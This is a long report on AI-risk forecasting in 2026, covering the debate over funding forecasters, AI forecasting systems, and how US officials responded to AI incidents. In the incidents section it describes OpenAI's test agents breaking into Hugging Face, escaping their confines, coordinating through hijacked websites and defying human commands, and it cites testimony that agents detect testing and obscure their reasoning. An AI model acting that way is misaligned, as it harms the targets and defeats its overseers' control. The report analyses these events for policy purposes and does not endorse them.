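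In July 2026 OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches inside ChatGPT, its first such deal (Dina 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). The same arrangement could show odds on AI to far more people than will ever open a trading account. But several Kalshi contracts are about OpenAI, including the one on when it will achieve AGI, so OpenAI would be choosing which bets about itself its users saw.

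## 2026: the argument over whether forecasting changes decisions

Kalshi and Polymarket make their money from traders, but hardly anyone trades on AI risk, so the people who forecast it have relied heavily on charitable donors. In the spring of 2026, a successful forecaster published a post telling those donors to stop their funding. It set off a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several people who advise governments defended their work.

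### The case against paying for forecasts

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch estimates that donors linked to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and that volunteers and employees have spent thousands of person-years on it. Abramovitch ranked first on Manifold for about a year and earned a five-figure sum on Polymarket. He points out that his own standing would rise if people valued forecasting more.

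He argues that, for that much money, somebody should be able to name a forecast, a decision it changed and a better result. Malaria charities can point to about 200,000 lives saved. Farm animal campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and campaigners on AI can point to laws that passed or nearly did. He finds nothing comparable for forecasting.

Abramovitch thinks forecasters started with a tool and went looking for problems it could solve, as blockchain enthusiasts did. If organisations really needed forecasts, he says, they would hire teams of forecasters or pay for markets on the questions that mattered to them. Most of the money went to platforms and software instead. He suspects that donors kept paying because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture. He sees it as an enjoyable game that lets clever people be right and feels like useful work. He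 accepts that donors should sometimes back long shots, but only if they stop funding the ones that fail.

Some of this criticism would be unfair to any research. A charity can count mosquito nets and estimate the deaths they prevent, but a published forecast may help many readers slightly without anyone recording it. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wants donors to compare it with think tanks and providers of public data, though he admits that most attempts to measure what those organisations achieve have disappointed him too. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, agreed that enthusiasm had exceeded the evidence but thought it was too early to call the work a failure.

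### What the grant records show

Abramovitch says he added up the figures in the spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The funder's own totals are lower. It listed 22 forecasting grants worth over $26 million in May 2024, and 31 worth over $44 million by July 2025. A participant in the discussion put the programme's grants for all of 2025 at $15.9 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) dates $10.08 million of that to February, before the July count. Even if all the rest came after that count, the programme's total would have reached only about $50 million.

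His figures for individual organisations also look high. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists another $6.3 million for the institute, which also received $1.07 million for its expert panel and $100,000 for a benchmark. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* lists $200,000 for the Swift Centre, to run workshops for British policymakers, and $550,000 for Sage, which makes forecasting software.

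| | Abramovitch's figure | Grants the funder lists |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasting | Nearly $100 million | Over $44 million by July 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tens of millions | About $17.6 million |
| Swift Centre | Millions | $200,000 |
| Sage | Millions | $550,000 |

The last column is a minimum, because the funder also paid for some forecasting from other budgets, such as the expert panel, which its AI risk programme funded. Abramovitch also counts other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold. Another participant estimated that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and reached that figure only by including projects such as *AI 2027* and METR's tests of AI models. The Swift Centre replied that it had never received millions and earned most of its income from clients, and Abramovitch agreed to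 correct the post. His total is therefore probably too high unless forecasting is defined very broadly. This doesn't weaken his argument much, because spending $50 million without a documented better decision would also need explaining.

The report that the funder had closed its forecasting programme is accurate. Coefficient Giving has stated that its Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, but that it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including its AI fund. The programme had lasted just over two years. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced it in February 2024, with two full-time staff who took over work from the funder's AI governance team.

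The closure came before Abramovitch's post, so the post can't have caused it, and the funder gave no reason in its notice. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected at least $5 million of forecasting grants a year from the same source. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, called it the end of the programme. Nuño Sempere writes a newsletter about forecasting and disclosed that the funder would not renew a grant connected with it, so he lost money from the change. If the remaining grants go mainly through the AI fund, donors will compare forecasting with other ways of making AI safer, which is a harder test than comparing forecasting projects with each other.

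### Advice that outsiders can't read

Rosenberg replied in the same discussion that forecasts had changed important decisions, but that he could reveal few of them. He said the institute had advised senior US national security officials, and that its work had informed research at American and British agencies and AI companies' rules for deciding what safeguards more capable models need. Officials also took an interest in ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast, after its results showed that AI might match the best human forecasters within about a year.

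He named three public bodies that had heard presentations from the institute and stayed in contact with it: the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what laws will cost; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government; and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs British policy on AI. His account is good evidence that they were exposed to the institute's work, because any of the three could contradict him. But officials hear many presentations, and nothing public shows that one of these bodies opened an inquiry, moved staff or rewrote a paper because of what it heard.

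Rosenberg leads an organisation funded largely by grants, and Abramovitch politely told him that people find it hard to believe something when their job depends on not believing it. That interest is a reason to discount Rosenberg's judgement of how much the advice mattered, but a weaker reason to doubt that the meetings took place. He also volunteered points that don't help his case, writing that the impact of forecasting had been "far from the dream I've long had for it" and that he was unsure whether it would justify its cost in future.

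The case that Rosenberg thought he could discuss most openly involves a charity, Open Philanthropy. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI systems would soon get nearly perfect scores on most existing benchmarks. The results also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on participants' disagreement about AI's dangers. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says the charity told the institute that the tournament had contributed to the idea, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

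That gives the claim some traceable evidence, which the confidential cases lack. The claim is much weaker at ruling out other explanations, because anyone who followed AI could see models running out of benchmarks, and Rosenberg claims only that the tournament "partially inspired" the call. The decision-maker was also the institute's main funder, which already trusted it. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant to the institute under a call for benchmarks of AI agents. It is unclear whether Rosenberg meant this call, but if so, the institute received money from a programme it had helped to inspire.

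The Swift Centre made similar claims. One of its staff said that the Centre was advising a British minister's team on a central part of their policy, and that he was about to be seconded to one of the country's most influential decision-making committees to improve its forecasting. He didn't name the minister or the committee, or say what the policy was about. The Centre has a commercial interest in such claims because it sells this kind of advice. Still, a minister's office that takes advice from forecasters is giving forecasting some of its time, which would count as attention to AI risk if the policy concerned it.

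One official document does show a government paying for forecasts of AI risk. Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's register of contracts, lists a £66,201 contract for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". It ran from 8 January to 28 March 2024, starting about two months after the Bletchley summit, and the buyer awarded it without a competition. The contract suggests some government interest in such forecasts, but the sum is tiny beside the grants, and the register doesn't record what the supplier predicted or who read it.

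Because the details are secret, outsiders can't tell whether forecasters' advice changed national security policy or officials listened and then did what they had already planned. Rosenberg says the institute shows the details to its funders, who judge how valuable the work was. The funders see more than other outsiders, but they may prefer to think the work they paid for was worthwhile.

Eva Vivalt, an economist who works unpaid on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, suggested a way around this. Organisations could pool their private cases, without publishing the policies, and estimate what share of a budget forecasts inform and how much of that share they redirect. If a ministry with £1 billion used forecasts in programmes worth 5 percent of its budget, and the forecasts redirected a tenth of that money, they would have moved £5 million. The estimate would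 still not show whether the money was better spent as a result. Vivalt expects most organisations interested in forecasts to do nothing substantial with them. She offered to describe her own examples privately to an outside observer.

The institute also counts prominent citations of its work and has set targets for increasing them. Outsiders can easily check citations, and the International AI Safety Report and RAND's reports include some. But an organisation that aims for citations will get better at being cited, which may not mean it influences more decisions. The American intelligence market was cited but had no known effect on any decision.

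### Why accurate forecasts go unused

Adam Siegel has sold forecasting software for twenty years, first at Inkling Markets and since 2014 at Cultivate Labs. He says his two firms have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. According to his records, clients left because too few employees took part or because senior people didn't use accurate forecasts when they had them, and none left because of inaccurate forecasts or poor software.

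Siegel has watched organisations ignore good forecasts of product demand, launch dates, budget overruns and the results of their own staff surveys. Acting on those forecasts would have required leaders to admit a mistake or give up some control, which leaders protecting their positions seldom do. This also lowers participation, because employees have little reason to forecast for managers who don't read the results. Siegel agrees with Abramovitch that few decisions have demonstrably improved, but he blames the organisations and wants donors to spend less on accuracy and more on getting forecasts into decisions.

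Siegel has a commercial reason to say that his product was never at fault, and departing clients rarely tell a supplier frankly why they are leaving. He also decides which forecasts to call accurate. Interviews by Samotin and colleagues offer better support for his account, since the professionals they spoke to also blamed bureaucracy and uninterested leaders. But many of them added that people didn't know how accurate the tools were, so Siegel's records may show no clients leaving over inaccuracy simply because clients never checked.

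Siegel also explains why grants to influence governments produce so few visible results. A supplier to the US government needs former senior officials on its staff to get a meeting with the people who control budgets, and those officials are expensive. If the agency says yes, the contract may take months, or fall through because the agency has no suitable legal form of contract. By his account, an $8 million grant doesn't go far towards making forecasts part of a federal agency's routine.

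Apart from politics, a sensible leader may ignore a good forecast because it doesn't change which option is best. Suppose a department could spend £20 million on a safeguard that would prevent a £100 million loss from an AI-run cyberattack. On money alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the attack exceeds 20 percent. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 10 to 15 percent should not change the decision, but one that raises it from 15 to 25 percent should. The Founders Pledge employee made a similar point from experience, and knew of no important institution that would respond differently to 63 and 65 percent.

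A minister rarely states the threshold, so when the forecast reaches 25 percent she can decide that is still quite low. Siegel wants leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will move a decision. A minister who signed a note in January promising to buy the safeguard above 20 percent would find it awkward to refuse in June with the forecast at 25 percent. The note would also record what she intended before the forecast arrived, which would give researchers the evidence missing from the institute's confidential cases that a decision depended on a forecast.

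Some researchers already use forecasts this way. Vivalt, for example, uses them to decide how many people an experiment needs. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect the researcher hopes to detect, so if forecasters expect an effect half as large as she assumed, she must recruit four times as many participants. The forecast changes her decision because she has put it into a formula, and governments have few such formulas for AI.

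Her results also bear on another of Abramovitch's arguments, that one learns more by asking three smart people than by consulting a crowd. In her team's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60 percent, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60 percent, leaving roughly 16 percent of the original. Five forecasts were enough to get much of this improvement. Abramovitch is therefore right that a small group can provide much of the benefit, but asking three people and averaging their answers is itself forecasting, and researchers learned how to weight the answers by studying forecasters. However, the people on Vivalt's platform know the methods and the subject, and another participant in the argument doubted that the general public on Metaculus would do as well on technical questions.

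None of this directly tests whether officials who receive a forecast decide differently from officials who don't. Vivalt knew of no randomised trial of the question and was planning one. For now, the nearest evidence comes from experiments by Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues. Participants responded to the numbers they were shown but, unlike Siegel's clients, couldn't choose not to read them.

### Writing the advice as well as the forecast

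In February 2026 the Swift Centre announced a competition to turn forecasts into the kind of paper a minister reads. Its forecasters supplied probabilities and reasons on five subjects, all about events in the next 18 to 24 months:

- how independently the most advanced AI systems can act
- changes to jobs in British finance and IT
- a crash in the value of AI companies
- decisions by G20 countries on weapons that fire without human approval
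- biological threats from people who use language models

Each entrant chose one forecast and wrote advice on it to a particular political leader, using a short template modelled on British government advice, with background, up to three options and a recommendation. The organisers published 29 entries, and people with experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy graded them. One of the better papers advised India on its exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. Another proposed that a government develop its own AI for offensive hacking, which shows that a forecast of danger can lead an adviser to recommend more AI rather than less.

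The organiser had worked on policy and thought most papers on AI safety reviewed technical risks and avoided the difficult parts of implementation. He reduced policy to two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an intervention would change it. The Centre's forecasters made the first prediction and left the second to the entrants. The announced template covered each option's costs, risks and method, but not the new probability of the forecast event if the minister adopted the option. An entry could therefore give good advice without including that probability, which Jason Matheny had wanted in the White House.

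The competition also aimed to give ministers finished advice, skipping the early stages of government in which an issue slowly gathers publicity. The organiser says he has had great success with this approach. But he also argues that think tanks owe their influence mostly to their closeness to those in power. If so, an excellent paper from a newcomer will go unread unless somebody well connected delivers it. The Centre planned to send the best entries to its contacts in government and elsewhere, but no minister has publicly credited any of the entries.

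Siegel's own firm used to deliver probabilities, but now puts live forecasts inside a broader analysis that describes a few plausible futures, the factors that separate them and the points at which the client will have to choose. In his experience, senior people drop a 63 percent probability on a narrow question when they meet to discuss it, but keep the same number when it is part of a story that matches how they already think. He says the new format makes ignoring a forecast more visible and politically riskier, though it doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

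Rosenberg likewise thinks forecasts work best beside detailed research by named people who disagree with one another, and says nobody has written that research for most AI subjects. The Founders Pledge employee had interviewed people about setting up a forecasting team at a security think tank. Almost all the interviewees valued the discipline of writing clear questions and airing disagreements, and treated the probabilities as a side effect. Matheny had said much the same about the analysts who used the intelligence market.

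This approach is the most likely to influence officials, but it also makes that influence harder to prove. A reader may remember the story and forget the number, as seems to have happened when *AI 2027* reached the White House. And when an agency changes course after reading a long analysis, nobody can tell how much the forecasts in it contributed.

### AI forecasters and their government customers

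A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, and forecasting platforms cover only the questions that interest their users. AI systems remove both limits. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take a skilled person a week, and Rosenberg expects AI forecasts to become more than a hundred times cheaper. Officials could ask the exact question they face and get the reasons along with the probability. They could also attach confidential documents, which people in government told Rosenberg's institute they particularly wanted to do. Cosmic Bazaar, the British analysts' platform, allows only public information.

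Governments have begun to buy AI forecasting services. Hürriyet Daily News reported in October 2026 that Mantic, a forecasting company in London, had worked for the British government. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) quotes Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who sits on Mantic's board, as saying that government agencies around the world were interested and that some had already integrated its AI. He has a financial interest in the claim, and the company declined to name any customers. Neither report links the government work to AI risk, although Open Philanthropy had given Mantic $610,000 partly to apply its technology to AI governance. Toby Shevlane, who runs Mantic, had the idea for the company at Google DeepMind, where he needed help predicting world events that affected AI.

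AI systems are probably about as accurate as good human forecasters on ordinary questions. In May 2026 they still seemed to be behind. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that the site's Pro Forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems matched superforecasters on its own questions, according to Hindustan Times. The AI victory in the Metaculus tournament that ended in September also supports this, but luck can have a large effect on a single tournament.

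A more accurate forecast may still not help an official much. Early in that tournament, Mantic gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40 percent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30 percent, and he won. Mantic's Brier score on that forecast was about 0.36, against 0.49 for the consensus (lower is better). But both forecasts gave him less than an even chance, so a foreign ministry that prepared only for the more likely result would have made the same mistake with either.

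Policy questions are harder for these systems than elections. Around 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts and seemed not to fully understand the questions. A year later the institute's researchers would not guess whether the newest systems were better or worse at conditional forecasts than an average intelligent person, though they thought the systems were still worse than superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

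A good conditional forecast also has to separate the effect of a policy from the circumstances that led the government to adopt it. An AI could do this by working through many combinations of circumstances and changing only the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but fairly easy for a machine. One company does something similar, but nobody has published a test of how well it works, because a country can't both adopt and reject the same law to compare the results.

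The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload the same saved game repeatedly, change one decision and see what follows, so they know a policy's true effect, which is rarely possible outside a game. A system that fails this test should not advise a minister on AI law, but passing shows only that it can reason about causes in a world with fixed rules and complete records, which is very different from a real economy.

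The best AI forecasters, like the best humans, have also underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5 percent, which forecasters now count among their misses. According to the institute's researchers, telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't correct the error, because the system just raises its numbers on every AI question without working out the consequences. An official can reasonably consult one of these systems today about a coup or an election, but early warning of AI risk is where the systems' record is worst. Mantic's forecasts also come from models made by other AI companies, whose products may be the subject of the question.

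Buyers also need a way to check suppliers' claims. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) covered an investigation by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, into whether a company had misled US military commands about its ability to predict world events. This is an allegation and doesn't concern Mantic. An agency could guard against the problem by requiring every supplier to forecast some questions that resolve before the contract ends and scoring the answers itself, as IARPA did with its university teams.

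## 2026: what governments reacted to as AI incidents mounted

Governments bought few forecasts of AI risk in 2026 and took most of their warnings from events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Within ten weeks, Congress had held hearings and opened an investigation, one senator had included a percentage chance of human extinction in an official letter, and President Trump had signed a safety agreement with the heads of the largest AI companies. The order of events and the reasons officials gave help separate the effect of the incident from the effect of predictions.

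### Before the breach

Some of the year's activity came too early to be a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's aims, which do not include preventing loss of control: protecting children, keeping electricity prices down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use the technology.

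In April, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a live demonstration of AI misuse, which they could judge without having to trust a forecaster's probability estimate. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". Fake images had similarly worried President Biden in 2023.

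In early June, Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their most advanced models and let it evaluate them. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the bill would require developers of frontier models to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether they followed their own safety plans and whether those plans were good enough. In return, Congress would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were also doubtful about the bill.

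The bill matters for the timing test because it was the most serious federal proposal on AI safety so far, and its sponsors published it more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. That week, Anthropic was warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself, and it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. This was a prediction, but it came from a company and had no date or probability.

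### The first reactions to Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the following week, Senator Maria Cantwell called it "an unprecedented security incident" and asked a witness about the need for strong federal testing of AI. On 31 July, the consumer campaign group Public Citizen demanded a congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). An oversight letter to OpenAI, published by Rep. Casar's office, also gave the incident as its cause and expressed concern that a model might have escaped its confines for days without anybody noticing and attacked other firms in defiance of human commands.

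Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the summer's incidents to promote a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, co-sponsored it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, argues that a person who had done the same thing would have committed a felony.

Five Democratic senators complained in August that the Trump administration had been too passive about the breach at Hugging Face and too heavy-handed elsewhere. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, their example of overreach was the Commerce Department's decision to suspend all foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They feared that erratic policy would push buyers towards Chinese AI. The suspension was disruptive, but it was a binding decision about dangerous models, and the administration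 made it before the breach.

None of these politicians needed a forecast to make the argument. Legislators can act on an incident more easily than on a Metaculus median, because an incident involves a company they can write to and demand documents from.

### A resignation and a percentage

The pressure on Congress grew sharply on 8 September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for only four months, resigned, gave up his equity and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who were staying at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. ("Dozens" is a reporter's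 estimate. A count of how often members mentioned AI risk before and after Coxon's post would be better evidence.)

Some responses that week still rested on the July incident. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September because new evidence suggested that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another, and because he had read that OpenAI restricted independent auditing (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who also cited Hugging Face, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Sanders justified the bill by saying that the companies' own leaders admitted they didn't fully understand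 the technology and were losing control of it (Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September. His letter contained 16 questions about the break-in, and he complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at "greater than 10%". CyberScoop quotes him as saying he would look into the hacking incident "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

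This is the clearest case of a stated probability of extinction appearing in an official document and accompanying an official act. The link to the warnings is explicit, and the timing fits, since Hawley wrote two days after Coxon's post, whereas OpenAI had disclosed its role seven weeks earlier and published its full report in late August. The warnings probably explain why he acted that week and why he widened the subject to extinction. But OpenAI's report gave him plenty to investigate without any prediction, and a senator with oversight of disasters would likely have asked the company about a runaway swarm of hacking agents anyway.

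The warnings and the Hugging Face breach also strengthened each other. Without the breach, Coxon would have been one more researcher with an alarming opinion, and his resignation gave politicians a reason to treat the breach as an early sign of something worse. His sacrifice may have mattered as much as his opinion. Forecasters who give a high probability of catastrophe on Metaculus risk only points, while Coxon gave up shares in one of the world's most valuable AI companies.

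Alarming predictions put some officials off. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who wouldn't be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member supported a special committee on AI, partly so their staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), which was published beforehand. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 pause letter; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Hinton may well have given the senators a probability, but outsiders can't check. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) make the same complaint about Chuck Schumer's private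 forums of 2023 in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

That weekend the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed slowing the pace of development. House Democrats had already asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep members in Washington until they passed safeguards. Johnson refused, and the House went home to campaign. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a Formosa Deportiva article that appears to reproduce a CNBC report, quotes him arguing that hasty regulation would lose the race with China.

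### What the White House agreed to

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments had resumed official talks on AI in May, after a break since 2024, so the talks themselves cannot have been a reaction to the summer's events, but an incident channel would have been a natural addition after July.

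On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits the companies to internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee that follows up on problems. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech* reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Forecasters have likewise struggled for years to define AGI.

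After meeting the company heads, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its stated task is to coordinate the federal government so that the United States keeps its lead. The Force's officials had met the companies again by early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to have their safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and that the independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027. It adds that Trump does not share the fear of AI escaping human control.

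The White House therefore gave competition as the reason for its most visible acts and relied on the companies for safety. The company heads, who had just said publicly that they wanted to slow down, probably persuaded it to do anything about safety at all. Their predictions may have influenced Trump in private, but the public account of the accord includes no dates or probabilities.

### Whose numbers reached Congress

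Hawley's subcommittee held its "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, testified that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to automate the whole process of AI research and that he would "guess about 50% chance by end of 2028" that they would succeed (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

He used Hugging Face as an example several times. The swarm of agents there had been about a thousand strong, he said, and automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger. He predicted that such agents would be harder to catch because they increasingly know when people are testing them and their written reasoning is becoming less readable. One of his two proposals was to cut the share of computing power that the two companies spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent. He suggested checking whether a slowdown was real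 by seeing whether the trend towards automated research bent downwards.

This is the best example in 2026 of a forecaster using a forecast in front of a legislature, and the senators were certainly exposed to it. Yet Kokotajlo was there because of an incident, and the reported discussion was mostly about other things. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes how Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause, like any other manufacturer, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents. Krishnan doesn't mention the 50 percent. Hawley's position on liability also doesn't depend on it, since the rule he wants would make sense if AI caused only ordinary accidents. (It would be useless against extinction, which leaves nobody to sue.)

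Three probabilities were prominent that autumn.

| Number | Whose estimate | Of what | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | Three Anthropic researchers | AI kills all human beings within the next decade | Hawley, writing to OpenAI |
| About 50% | Kokotajlo | AI companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo, testifying to the Senate |
| 1 in 4 | Dario Amodei, in 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | The press |

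They measure three different things, and only the first is an estimate of extinction. Amodei's phrase could cover a lasting dictatorship or an economic collapse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' plans to Russian roulette in an Associated Press interview. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death, so Amodei's figure is worse than those odds if he meant an outcome as bad as death.

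By the time the researchers' figure reached OpenAI, its timeframe had changed slightly, from the end of the decade in Coxon's writing to the next decade in Hawley's. If a 10 percent risk over ten years were spread evenly, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. The posts that Solender quotes from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks contain no percentage, so Hawley or his staff must have found the figure in something else the researchers had written or said.

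The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament produced medians for 2050 of 1.1 percent among AI experts and 0.03 percent among superforecasters. Hawley's figure is at least nine times the first and more than 300 times the second, and it covers a shorter period. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, which is a fair reason to distrust its numbers. But the choice of source clearly mattered more than any refinement of method could have.

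He presumably chose the researchers because he was writing to an AI company, which can't easily dismiss people who build the same product as ignorant. He also used the number to justify asking questions, which needs less support than a restriction would. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no government should limit people's freedom because of such a figure. That objection would apply more to the Sanders bill, but Sanders relied on the companies' admissions instead of a percentage.

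The predictions in press coverage of that autumn's letters, bills and hearings come from researchers, company heads and Kokotajlo. The coverage includes no Metaculus medians, Kalshi or Polymarket prices, or results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. An official may still have seen one of these without mentioning it.

### Metaculus dates beside the official record

If governments had been following the best-known Metaculus forecasts, one would expect them to become more active as the forecast dates drew nearer. Over the long run, the estimates that Sarma and colleagues review did move decades closer while governments went from ignoring AI risk to holding summits about it, but the two do not seem to have moved together in the last year and a half.

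The table uses dated copies of Anthony's January 2020 question on the first "weakly general AI". The "middle half" runs from the date by which forecasters saw a 25 percent chance that such an AI would have arrived to the date by which they saw a 75 percent chance.

| Date of copy | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Time until the median | Government acts around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 32 months | Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris |
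| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 21 months | The EU publishes its code of practice, the White House *Winning the Race* |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months | Companies sign the EU code |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 months | Britain's AI Security Institute is about to publish its trends report |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | 25 months | The Senate discusses the Hugging Face breach |

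Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later while officials became more active. An official guided by Metaculus would have had a reason to relax, so the extra activity in 2026 can't have been a response to a falling median on this question. The median for the other well-known question, on the first "general AI system", changed little overall. It was July 2032 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026.

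Much of the change comes from the passage of time, so the later date doesn't mean that forecasters had become calmer about AI. In August 2025 they gave a 25 percent chance that the system would arrive before 9 January 2026 and a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 19 April 2027. Linear interpolation between those points gives about a 36 percent chance of arrival by 26 July 2026, but the question was still open on that date. Ruling out the dates that had passed leaves 64 percent of the old forecast, so the new median is the date at which the old forecast had reached 68 percent (the lost 36 plus half of 64). That date is some time in 2029, depending on how one draws the curve between the published points.

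The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, which is earlier. So forecasters may have become a little more confident that such a system was close, even though their headline date had moved later. The calculation is tentative, because a 25 percent chance for the next four months looks odd, and some of that probability may have come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts for a while. But a journalist who reported in July 2026 that forecasters now expected AI later would have misled readers, and an official who relied on the headline date could have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

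Copies of these pages also need checking. One copy with a storage date in September 2025 shows a median of November 2027, which looks like a sudden jump. But it lists 1,516 forecasters, fewer than the 1,523 in the copy from the previous February, so it must be an older page. Two copies from the same day in February 2025 give dates for the "general AI system" that are more than two years apart, July 2032 and April 2030.

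Government action may have moved these dates. The last copy in the table is from five days after OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't include reactions to Coxon, the accord or the company heads' promises to slow down. If forecasters believed those promises, then during the autumn they would have moved the median to a later date, and politics would have influenced the forecast.

The larger difficulty is that the question doesn't measure what officials were worried about. OpenAI's agents broke into a company without meeting the question's criteria, and the relevant Metaculus question, on unauthorised access by AI, had attracted hardly any forecasters. The comparison shows that officials did not need a falling median to become concerned, but not whether any of them read Metaculus or would have heeded a good forecast of a break-in.

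### The 2023 forecast of inaction

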